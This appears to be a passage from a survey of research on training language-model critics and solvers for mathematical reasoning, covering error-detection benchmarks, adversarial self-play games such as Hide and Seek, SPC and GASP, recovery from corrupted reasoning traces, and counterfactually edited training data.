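In *MAMath-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted one defect in each of 203 correct solutions and asked AI systems to find it. The table applies their five kinds of defect to a four-step solution of the price problem: (1) 25% of $40 is $10. (2) The price falls to $30. (3) 25% of $30 is $7.50. (4) The final price is $37.50.

| Defect | Example | Solutions tested | How often systems found it |
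|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | Step 3 gives $8.50 | 83 | Very often, for several systems |
| Repeated step | Step 2 appears twice | 30 | Very often, for several systems |
| Missing step | Step 2 is absent | 30 | Only moderately often, even for strong systems |
| Redundant step | "$30 is less than $40" follows step 2 | 30 | Less than about a third of the time, for every system |
| Swapped steps | Step 3 comes before step 2 | 30 | Almost never, for most systems |

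The systems included GPT-5.4 and several teams of agents built on GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reader can spot a wrong or repeated step locally, but has to track which steps depend on which to notice that steps have been swapped.

The scoring may also explain part of the difference. A system had to name both the location and the type of the defect, so one that found the redundant step but called it a repetition got no credit. In the price example, the swapped solution contains only true statements and ends in the right answer, so failing to object to it is much less serious than accepting $8.50. The low scores for redundant and swapped steps therefore don't mean that these systems would miss errors that lead to a wrong answer.

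ProcessBench, an established test from 2024, uses errors that models made by accident. It contains solutions by 12 models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the whole solution as sound, and a critic has to do the same. If a is the critic's accuracy on faulty solutions and b is its accuracy on sound ones, its score is

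F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

This formula gives a low score to a critic that approves nearly everything. On one of the harder collections, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct accepted 96.3% of the error-free solutions but located only 19.0% of the errors, which gives an F1 of 31.7. The comparison in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) includes this result and an average F1 of 87.9 for o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

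In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured scores of 84.4 for Gemini-3.8-flash, 81.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 80.1 for GPT-5.5, all with thinking turned on. Neither comparison includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the best current score is probably higher.

Training a model specifically as a critic doesn't guarantee an advantage. Zhang and colleagues trained critics partly on errors planted in correct solutions, and their four-billion-parameter critic scored 74.3. Sun and colleagues measured 73.6 for Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model of the same size, with its thinking mode on and 54.1 with it off.

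Skill at finding mathematical errors also transfers poorly to other subjects. Sun and colleagues built a similar test from 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model that scores individual steps in mathematics, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.4 on this test, where Gemini-3.8-flash averaged 64.4. Some critics flag correct steps more often than they miss real errors. With thinking off, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the first real error in 41.7% of the faulty solutions and missed the real error in 18.1%.

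### Hide and Seek

A fixed set of planted errors can become too easy as a critic improves. In *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025) addressed this with a game between two roles. Sneaky writes a wrong solution meant to look right, and Diagnosis reports what is wrong with it. One model, Qwen3-4B, plays both roles under different prompts, so training it in one role also changes how it plays the other.

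A third model, which doesn't train, uses the report to repair the solution. It doesn't see the original problem, so its success depends heavily on what the report tells it. Zou and colleagues combine the goals of each role with the function

R(m, s) = max(m, 0.05) · (0.6 + 0.4s)

where m measures the main goal and s a secondary one. Sneaky's main goal is a wrong answer, and its secondary goal is to defeat the diagnosis and the repair. Diagnosis must first judge correctly whether the solution is wrong, and then help the repair succeed. Zou and colleagues apply the function several times, to include format and length as well. If those are satisfactory and Sneaky's answer is wrong, the rewards come out as follows:

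| Outcome | Sneaky's reward | Diagnosis's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis detects the error and the repair succeeds | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Diagnosis detects the error but the repair fails | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Diagnosis misses the error but the repair succeeds | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Diagnosis misses the error and the repair fails | 0.99 | 0.03 |

If Sneaky gives a correct answer by accident, it earns at most 0.05.

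In each round, Sneaky writes eight solutions to a problem, Diagnosis reports on each one, and the third model attempts the repairs. A GRPO update then trains Sneaky to favour the solutions that received the highest rewards. Diagnosis next writes eight reports on the highest-reward solution, and a second update trains it to favour the most useful reports. Training lasted 600 steps on problems from GSM8K, MATH and NuminaMath-TIR, another mathematics collection.

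Diagnosis has a large advantage over an ordinary critic because it is given the reference answer. It can detect a wrong solution by comparing two numbers, without following the argument. Only the repair part of its reward encourages explaining the error, and a report that only revealed the reference answer could earn that part too.

### Avoiding trivial errors

Zou and colleagues checked Sneaky's solutions for two kinds of trivial error. One is a changed final answer, as when correct working leads to $37.50 but the solution ends with $40. The other is an openly flagged mistake, such as "I will now wrongly add back the $10". On NuminaMath-TIR, 92.6% of Sneaky's solutions contained neither.

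They compared this with a generator rewarded for fooling a fixed reward model, a simpler version of the approach behind PNS. About 94.6% of that generator's solutions contained an openly flagged mistake. A generator trained only to be wrong, with no opponent or reward model, changed the final answer in 31.9% of its solutions.

Sneaky's errors were also the hardest to repair. Five models that diagnosed and repaired the solutions themselves failed 56.2% of the time on Sneaky's errors, 38.5% on those written to fool the reward model, and 27.4% on those from the generator trained only to be wrong. Differences in the number of trivial errors can't fully explain this ranking, because the generator that tried to fool the reward model wrote many more trivial errors than the one trained only to be wrong, yet its errors were harder to repair.

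To test the diagnoses, Zou and colleagues had the same five models repair Sneaky's solutions with their own reports and with reports from the trained Diagnosis role. These are the average success rates in percent over three test sets:

| Model making the repair | With its own report | With the trained role's report |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.8 | 65.8 |
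| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 67.0 |

The gains are large, but the test favours the trained role because its training used errors from the same opponent. When GPT-4o compared pairs of reports on 94 NuminaMath-TIR problems, it also judged most pairs to be ties (59 to 73, depending on the model).

The repair rates are low compared with solving the problems from scratch. On GSM8K, repairs based on the trained model's reports succeeded 80% to 83% of the time, whereas Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an older model, solves 85.4% of the test problems. Zou and colleagues didn't test whether the game made Qwen3-4B a better solver. It might even have made the model worse, since half the game is practice at writing wrong answers.

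### The same game one step at a time

*SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar game on single steps. A sneaky generator rewrites a correct step from a partial solution to include a subtle error. The critic reads the problem and the solution up to that step, then decides whether the step is correct. Unlike Diagnosis, it doesn't see a reference answer. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1.

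In one example, the task is to convert the binary number 1011001 to base 4. The original step correctly gives 1121. The generator changes this to 11121, and the critic detects the extra digit.

To test whether a rewritten step does damage, a solver repeatedly completes the solution from the original step and from the rewrite, as in per-step DPO. The rewrite enters the game only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the rewrite. Training also penalizes the generator for harmless rewrites. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed that penalty, the share of its rewrites that did enough damage to pass fell from 25.4% to 12.1%.

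Both players started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and first learned their roles from steps that people had labeled. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the critic on ProcessBench by asking it only whether a given step was correct, so the results aren't comparable with the F1 scores above. Accuracy was 62.8% for the original model, 70.8% after the initial training, 76.8% after one round of the game and 77.7% after two. GPT-4o scored 70.1%. The critic also improved from 54.9% to 60.5% over the two rounds on DeltaBench, a test with longer reasoning than it had trained on.

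The second round worked only when the new generator played against the older critic, apparently because errors that rarely fool a critic teach it little. The generator fooled the new critic just 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's accuracy to 72.0%. It fooled the older critic 32.5% of the time, and adding data from those games brought the critic's accuracy to its final 77.7%.

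### Better answers from the same solver

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used their critic to help solvers while they work on a problem. The solver writes one step, the critic checks it, and the solver tries again if the critic flags an error, up to five times. Another way to use extra computation is to sample five solutions and take the most common answer. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500.

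| Solver | Alone | Vote of five | With the critic | Critic and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | 55.6 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.7 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 94.0 |

The critic alone improved accuracy about as much as voting alone. Using both improved it more, so the critic provides a benefit that voting doesn't. But the solvers' weights never changed, and without the critic their accuracy would return to the values in the first column.

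A more accurate critic may not help even at answer time. In *RefCritic* (2025), critics fine-tuned on worked examples of criticism judged solutions to AIME 2025 problems more accurately than the original models did, but their feedback did little to improve the solver's revisions. The critics typically pointed out the error without explaining how to fix it. *Critique-RL* (2025) addresses this by training the critic in two stages, first to detect errors and then to make suggestions that lead to a correct revision.

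### Does practice at checking improve solving?

A solver may be able to recognize errors that it still makes. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three models working on difficult mathematics judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. A model that approved every step it wrote would judge correctly only as often as it wrote correct steps, so the models must have recognized some of their own mistakes. Training might teach them to use that ability while solving.

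Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one copy of a model with GRPO to solve problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. The second copy was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and received no reward for solving problems. They also trained models on both tasks, either in alternating phases or mixed within each update. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over six mathematics tests.

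| Model | Solving only | Checking only | Alternating | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 | 37.2 |

Models trained only to check solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and their answers were much shorter. The 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 after training on solving. This result is the best evidence that learning to spot errors can change the solver itself, because the models answered without a critic.

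The training on solving appears to have been weak, which makes the comparison less impressive. On four of the tests, Chen, Wang and colleagues also measured the 1.5B model's accuracy with voting among 32 solutions. The mean was 23.1% before training, 23.4% after training on solving and 25.1% after training on checking, so training on checking gave a small gain and training on solving barely helped.

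Training on checking may not have improved the 7B model's performance on MATH500. The model scored 74.7% after training on checking and 70.9% after training on solving. Xu and colleagues measured 74.4% for Qwen2.5-7B with no further training, though they used the full MATH test, so the comparison is approximate. Training on solving seems to have made the model worse.

Checking and solving also didn't always improve together. When the models judged solutions written by another model, training on checking raised the 3B model's accuracy from 59.8% to 65.7%, while training on solving lowered it to 55.2%. At 7B, training on checking raised accuracy from 64.5% to 69.5%, and training on solving raised it to 68.8%. The 7B model trained only on checking was slightly worse at solving than the one trained only on solving. Mixing the two tasks at 7B also gave a worse solver than training on solving alone,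 so how the tasks are combined affects solving ability.

### Training a solver and a critic together

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, a paper presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, trained a solver and a separate critic at the same time. The main solver was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the critic was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the same model. The critic divides each solution into slices of around 320 tokens or less and judges whether each slice is sound. The solver's reward is

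1 if the final answer is correct (0 otherwise) + the fraction of slices judged sound

If the critic approves eight of ten slices, a solution with a correct answer gets a reward of 1.8 and one with a wrong answer gets 0.8. The solver can therefore learn from differences between its attempts even when all of them fail, which it can't do under plain GRPO with a final-answer check.

The critic gets an alignment reward when its verdicts match the correctness of the final answer, and a discriminator reward when it distinguishes the solver's slices from slices of reference solutions. In one published example, the solver wrote that every multiple of 4 is the difference of two positive squares. The critic flagged 4 as a counterexample, since 4 = 2² − 0² and 0 isn't positive. But it accepted the claim that every odd number is such a difference, which fails for 1 because 1 = 1² − 0².

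After training, the solver works without the critic, so any improvement is in the solver itself. Its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 61.3% on AIME 2024, and that of a Llama solver with eight billion parameters rose from 43.7% to 53.7%. Some of this came from ordinary reinforcement learning, as Liu and colleagues found when they added the parts one at a time for the first solver:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
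|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Final-answer reward only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With an ordinary critic, fixed | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| With a critic trained beforehand, then fixed | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| With a critic still learning, alignment reward only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| With a critic still learning, discriminator reward only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| With a critic still learning, both rewards | 61.3 | 44.3 |

An ordinary critic made almost no difference. Training the critic beforehand helped, and continuing to train it alongside the solver helped more. The full method scored 5.0 points higher on AIME 2024 and 3.6 points higher on AIME 2025 than the final-answer reward alone. Liu and colleagues averaged over three training runs and 30 attempts per problem. Even so, by the rule of thumb applied to PNS, the standard error on AIME 2024 is about 4 points, so the 5-point gain could be partly luck.

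It also isn't clear how much of the gain comes from finding errors. The discriminator reward teaches the critic to recognize reference solutions, and the solver then gets a higher reward for resembling them. The training set's solutions come from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so the solver may be learning to imitate a better model. The discriminator reward improved the solver slightly more than the alignment reward, which is closer to error detection. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues used the method to make a solver's reasoning resemble Gemini's. Experts who tried to tell the two apart succeeded 82.3% of the time before training and 55.9% afterwards, close to guessing.

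The critic's scores can help train the solver without any check of the final answer. Liu and colleagues stopped each solution after three slices and rewarded the solver only with the critic's verdicts. The solver reached 57.7% on AIME 2024 in six hours of training, while ordinary reinforcement learning took 16 hours to reach 56.3%. These results all measure the solver, so testing the critic on ProcessBench at several points in training would help show whether the solver improved because the critic got better at finding errors.

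## Training models to recover from a corrupted partial solution

A solver can sometimes notice an error partway through its own work and still reach the right answer without a critic. Researchers test this ability, called recovery, by altering a partial solution and letting the solver continue from it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) compares accuracy with and without the alteration, so a solver that always recovers shows no drop in accuracy.

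### Seven ways to disturb a trace

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used only problems that every model had solved. They cut each model's own trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes. Here is how the changes might look in the price problem, just after the price falls to $30:

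| Group | Change | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Another model writes a correct next step | "I need to find 25% of $30." |
| Benign | Another model rewords the whole trace so far | "A 25% reduction takes off $10, leaving $30." |
| Neutral | Random characters make up a third of the step | "Tqhe 7pri#ce fxal2ls" |
| Neutral | A Wikipedia passage replaces the step | A paragraph about medieval Norway |
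| Adversarial | Another model writes a wrong next step | "25% of $30 is $10." |
| Adversarial | Another model adds a false fact | "I know that equal percentage changes cancel." |
| Adversarial | Reasoning about another topic replaces the step | "Okay, so I need to explain how volcanoes form." |

The original model then continued the trace eight times. It passed if at least five of the eight continuations ended in the right answer. Most models passed nearly every time, whatever the change, in mathematics, science and logic. The smallest model did worst. This table gives accuracy in percent on logic problems after one wrong step and after five, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them:

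| Model | One wrong step | Five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 45.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 84.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 |

Recovery depended mostly on which model continued the trace. QwQ-32B solved 97.1% of problems when it continued altered traces from the 1.5B model. The 1.5B model solved only 67.1% when it continued traces from QwQ-32B, barely more than the 65.3% it solved when it continued its own.

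*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) also found that early changes did the most damage, in tests that inserted part of a model's reasoning about a different problem. Most models restate the problem at the start of a trace. When Li and Goyal left that first paragraph in place, average recovery exceeded 83.5% for 13 of their 15 models.

Their insertions were a fifth as long as a whole trace, while most of von Recum and colleagues' changes affected a single step. Models recovered less often from the longer insertions. On mathematics problems that all 15 models could normally solve, recovery averaged 74.9% and was largely unrelated to ordinary accuracy. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the usual mathematics tests, at 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

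### Doubt and longer traces

In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?" Von Recum and colleagues found that this share rose sharply after neutral and adversarial changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. After rewording, it fell to under 8%. The reworded traces expressed little doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Rewording also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it was supposed to be harmless.

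This fits the idea that doubt helps models recover, but rewording can also lose information. GPT-5.1 judged that 7% of a sample of reworded mathematics traces were not equivalent to the originals. A more direct test added the word "Wait" after each change. When reasoning on logic problems was disturbed 10% of the way through, this raised the pass rate by 20.5 percentage points if the inserted text was about another topic, but by only 0.9 points if it was a wrong step. The clearest benefit of prompting doubt was therefore in getting a model back to the right problem, although most models already recovered from wrong steps, which left little room for improvement there.

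Models also wrote more when recovering. A wrong step lengthened the trace by 9% to 32% for eight of the nine models in the length comparison. Wikipedia passages lengthened traces by 229% on average, or 110% without the 1.5B model and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. The 1.5B model's traces grew by 665%. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus's traces grew about fivefold even after a correct step, so recovering from errors can't explain all of its extra length.

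### Errors built from altered programs

Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, made corrupted solutions by way of computer code. For each GSM8K problem, DeepSeek-V3 turned the correct solution into a short Python program, introduced an error into the program, and turned the result back into prose. For the price problem, the program might be:

- price = 40
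- sale = price × 0.75
- final = sale × 1.25

Changing the last line to final = sale + 0.25 × price gives $40, the answer that the familiar misconception produces. An edit to a program can carry through to every later line, so the prose stays consistent with the error. RISE, by contrast, corrupts a single step of a solution.

Shah and colleagues corrupted solutions in seven ways. They changed a starting value, altered the first or last calculation, or added or removed a step near the middle or end. Applying all seven edits to the solutions of 1,319 problems gave 9,233 versions, and they discarded the 163 whose final answer had not changed.

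They then gave these solutions, followed by "Wait," to 40 saved versions of OLMo-2 models from different points in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Every version solved at least one of the 9,070 corrupted GSM8K problems, but this is weak evidence with so many problems. The steady improvement in accuracy is more informative, with a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and the logarithm of the computation used in pre-training. Models therefore start to acquire the ability to recover from errors before any reinforcement learning.

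The models improved much less at correcting their own wrong answers, where the correlation was only 0.26. That test was harder because it included only questions that every saved version of a given model size had failed. But it is closer to ordinary use, where solvers tend to make errors on problems they find difficult.

### A polluter against a solver

Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to recover from a corrupted partial solution in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*. In their method, GASP, one model plays two roles, as in the games used to train critics. It acts as a polluter that corrupts part of a correct solution and as a solver that continues from the corrupted text.

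Training used MATH problems that the starting model had solved in four out of four attempts, so that a failure would more likely come from the corruption than from the problem. The solver writes a correct solution, and the method keeps the first 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of it. The polluter then rewrites roughly the next 10%. Its instructions are to change numbers that are already there, keep the style, and make at least one mathematical statement false. A round on the price problem might produce these texts:

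| Text | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Solver | "25% of $40 is $10, so the price falls to $30." |
| Original next step | Solver | "25% of $30 is $7.50." |
| Corrupted step | Polluter | "25% of $30 is $10." |
| Failed continuation | Solver | "Adding $10 gives a final price of $40." |
| Successful continuation | Solver | "Wait, a quarter of $30 is $7.50. The final price is $37.50." |

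The solver sees the problem, the opening and the corrupted step, but not the original step. The rewards are

- R = 1 for the solver if its final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise
- 1 − R for the polluter

The solver receives a reward of 1 if its continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the polluter receives the opposite. GRPO trains the solver on groups of 64 continuations of the same corrupted text, and the polluter on groups of corruptions of the same step. Training alternates between five updates for the solver and five for the polluter.

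The polluter is instructed to introduce a subtle error, but its reward doesn't depend on whether the text is plausible, whereas PNS and Hide and Seek also score the quality of the writing. Li and colleagues limited each continuation to 1,024 tokens during training, so the polluter could also win by making the solver exceed that limit.

### Learning from its own repairs

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all 64 continuations fail. With a recovery rate of p, the chance that a group contains at least one success is

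1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴

At p = 0.1%, that is only about 6%. Li and colleagues therefore added a term that trains the solver to imitate repairs. The model sees both the original step and the corrupted one, and writes a short correction such as "That can't be right, since a quarter of $30 is $7.50." It then learns to produce this correction when it sees only the corrupted version. The full objective for the solver is

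J = J_GRPO + λ · log π(repair | problem, opening, corrupted step)

where λ is 0.07 for most of the models and falls to zero by the end of training.

The solver could imitate repairs by GPT-5 instead, but Li and colleagues found that it gave those a lower probability than its own. They show that, under certain assumptions, the benefit of a small training step is roughly proportional to

π(repair) · Q · ‖∇ log π(repair)‖²

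where Q is the chance of success after the repair and the last factor is the squared size of the gradient. A repair that the solver is more likely to write therefore helps more, if the gradients are about equally large. But unlikely text usually has larger gradients, so the real advantage may be smaller than this suggests.

Imitation made a large difference in practice. The table gives recovery in percent on GSM8K for the smallest and largest solvers, including problems that they don't reliably solve:

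| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| Game without imitation | 26.3 | 34.4 |
| Own repairs, polluter not trained | 30.8 | 40.2 |
| Game with GPT-5's repairs | 35.5 | 46.4 |
| Own repairs, GPT-5 as polluter | 74.2 | 83.0 |
| Full method | 78.5 | 85.7 |

Replacing the trained polluter with GPT-5 lowered the solver's score by only 3 to 4 points, so a good source of corruptions seems to matter more than an opponent that adapts. GPT-5 also wrote the corruptions in the test, which should have favoured the solver that trained against GPT-5. The solver that trained against the trained polluter still did slightly better, which is weak evidence that it helps to train on errors that target the solver's own weaknesses.

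It is less clear that a shortage of successes explains the benefit of imitation. If the 1.5B solver recovered 9.8% of the time on every problem, a group of 64 attempts would contain a success more than 99% of the time. The explanation works only if recoveries were much rarer in training or came from a small share of the problems.

### Nearly perfect recovery from a doubtful start

This table shows results in percent before and after GASP. "Reliable" problems are those the solver had answered correctly in all four attempts. The error-finding test, MR-GSM8K, requires a model to locate the first error in a solution and explain it.

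| Solver | Ordinary GSM8K | Recovery, reliable | Recovery, all | Finding errors, reliable | Finding errors, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.7 to 70.3 | 12.4 to 95.6 | 9.8 to 78.5 | 12.1 to 87.4 | 4.5 to 43.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 67.9 to 72.4 | 14.3 to 98.6 | 10.2 to 79.7 | 13.8 to 90.2 | 6.2 to 46.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 to 82.9 | 13.8 to 98.2 | 8.9 to 81.2 | 15.4 to 92.8 | 10.7 to 59.3 |
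| Qwen3-8B | 84.9 to 93.7 | 14.7 to 98.7 | 7.2 to 85.7 | 18.2 to 95.1 | 16.2 to 72.7 |

These gains are very large, but the starting rates are suspiciously low. Li and Goyal measured recovery rates of 60.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 82.4% for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 85.9% for Qwen3-8B, on problems the models reliably solved. They used different distractions, but it would be surprising if one wrong number in a grade-school problem did far more harm than a long passage about something else.

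A length limit could explain part of the discrepancy. Li and Goyal allowed 32,000 tokens. If Li and colleagues tested their solvers with a limit near the 1,024 tokens used in training, many traces would have stopped before reaching an answer, especially since corruptions lengthen them. Training under the limit would then have taught the solvers to finish in time. Truncation would also explain why Qwen3-8B scored only 84.9% on ordinary GSM8K problems, when the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.8% in the RISE experiments. However, the version without imitation trained under the same limit and recovered much less often, so the limit is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Repeating the test with a generous limit would show how much of the gain remains.

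The comparison also lacks a solver that received the same amount of ordinary RLVR. The closest substitute is DeepScaleR, which is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. In Li and colleagues' test, its recovery rate on reliable problems was only 2 points higher than the original model's. In Li and Goyal's test, the difference was 22 points. Li and Goyal also trained two small models with GRPO on ordinary MATH problems, and recovery rose by 15 to 29 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning might therefore account for some of GASP's improvement.

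### Trouble the solver was not trained on

The recovery test closely resembles the training. Its problems are easier and its corruptions come from a different author, but the corruptions take the same form and appear at the same four points in a solution. Finding errors is a better test of transfer, since GASP never trains a solver to report where an error is. The solvers improved at finding errors even on programming problems, though the gains were smaller when the test included problems they couldn't reliably solve. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B rose from 8.4% to 82.1% on the programming problems it could reliably solve, but only from 2.9% to 16.9% on all of them.

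Li and colleagues also tested questions with altered vocabulary, grammar or meaning, which GASP doesn't train on. On the full set of altered GSM8K questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B improved from 33.3% to 64.8% and Qwen3-8B from 53.6% to 89.8%. The gap between ordinary and altered questions fell from 25 to 6 points for the smaller model and from 31 to 4 for the larger. Taken at face value, this is the broadest gain in robustness from any method covered so far.

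There are reasons to doubt that better recovery produced the gain on altered questions. Qwen3-8B scored 89.0% on them when trained to imitate GPT-5's repairs, almost the same as when trained on its own, although it recovered from corruptions only about half as often. The scores before training are again strange. DeepScaleR scored 39.2% on all the altered GSM8K questions but only 25.6% on altered versions of those it could reliably solve, which should have been easier. Qwen3-4B scored 19.8% on altered CommonsenseQA questions whose originals it reliably answered, about what guessing among the five options would give. Mild rewording is unlikely to reduce a model to guessing, so the low scores probably also reflect unfinished or unreadable answers.

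### A comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison for a simpler form of recovery training. A weak model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote wrong solutions to MATH problems. The solver continued from the first part of a wrong solution and earned a reward for reaching the right answer. Training updated the solver only on its own continuation, so the solver didn't learn to imitate the errors.

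The method adjusts how much of the wrong solution the solver sees. If ρ is the fraction shown and a is the share of 16 continuations that succeed, the update is

ρ ← ρ + 0.2 · (a − 0.75)

with ρ kept between 0 and 0.5. If 14 of the 16 succeed, a is 0.875 and the solver sees another 2.5% of the wrong solution next time. This keeps the problem difficult as the solver improves.

The table gives mean accuracy over four mathematics tests and one general reasoning test, all with ordinary prompts:

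| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 |
| GRPO from the start of correct solutions | 36.6 | 39.6 |
| GRPO from the start of wrong solutions | 42.2 | 44.9 |

Recovery training improved on ordinary GRPO by 2.6 and 1.9 points. Training the 4B solver to recover from random tokens instead of real errors gave 40.5%, so only about 1.7 points of its gain depended on using real errors. Using errors from an earlier version of the solver gave 40.7%. These errors initially caused more failures than the weak model's errors, but the solver soon learned to recover from them. Errors stop being useful once the solver can do this, as with the fixed pairs that Wu and colleagues studied.

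The recovery-trained 4B solver averaged 1,843 tokens per response during training, compared with 974 for ordinary GRPO, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. Xu and colleagues also trained a solver on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, where its success rate in unseen environments was 88.1%, compared with 79.9% after ordinary GRPO. This shows that the method works outside mathematics, but it doesn't test whether skill learned in mathematics transfers to the game, because the solver trained on the game itself.

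### How often this happens in use

Li and Goyal point out that outside text enters reasoning traces through tool outputs, code results and retrieved documents. A solver may also continue another model's work. But in ordinary use nobody secretly rewrites a tenth of a solver's reasoning, and none of the recovery experiments measured how often text from these sources is wrong or used errors collected from real tools.

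Solvers more often need to recover from their own mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found logical failures in 51.1% of reasoning models' traces on MMLU-Pro. On MATH500, these models recovered after 40.8% of detected failures, while models without long reasoning recovered after 17.8%. Both rates are far below the nearly perfect recovery that von Recum and colleagues measured for planted errors. This is partly because models tend to make their own mistakes on hard problems, while the planted errors were in problems the models could solve.

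GASP helped solvers much less with their own mistakes. When they retried GSM8K problems after seeing their own wrong solutions, training raised their success rate from 0.2–4.2% to 6.1–10.7%. Noticing an error is of limited use to a solver that can't replace it with a correct step, as Yang and colleagues found on problems their solver always failed.

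## Training on the question rewrites that make a solver fail

A solver that recovers from mistakes in its reasoning may still fail when someone rewords the question. Researchers use altered questions both to test models and to train them. Only some of these alterations change the answer, so a solver has to work out which ones do.

### Small edits that change the answer

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the sentiment of positive and negative film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The original and edited reviews differ mainly in what decides the label, like an arch and a near-arch in Winston's program.

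The edits break accidental associations between words and labels. In ordinary reviews, "romantic" appears more often in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones, so a simple classifier treats these words as signs of approval or dislike. Editors leave them alone because neither word expresses an opinion, so each appears under both labels and no longer predicts either.

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, and compared it with BERT trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews. Accuracy on edited test reviews was 95.1% with the edits and 86.1% without them. Training on the edits lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 90.2% to 88.5%, but raised it by 3.6 to 5.1 points on text from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp.

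Gardner, Basmova and colleagues used similar edits for testing in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Experts made small changes to items from ten test sets that usually changed the correct answer, such as replacing "shortest" with "longest". On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic based on a paragraph of text, a model's score fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the altered ones. The altered versions of one item form a contrast set, and the model got every version right in only 39.0% of these sets.

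The altered questions weren't much harder for people. The researchers tested themselves on four of the test sets, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. They wrote the edits without consulting a model, to avoid tailoring the test to one model's weaknesses.

### Why the training gains often failed to transfer

Later tests of counterfactual training were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 8,300 examples, made up of 1,700 originals and 6,600 edited versions of them. On text from other sources, it did no better than when trained on 8,300 unedited examples.

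Training on the edited data also made the model worse on one test, which adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence without changing the answer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an existing association between negative words and contradictions.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a more general explanation. Suppose the first sentence describes two children eating a pizza, and the second describes the two children eating something. An editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". After many edits like this, a model may learn to check only the verb and miss a change from "two children" to "three children".

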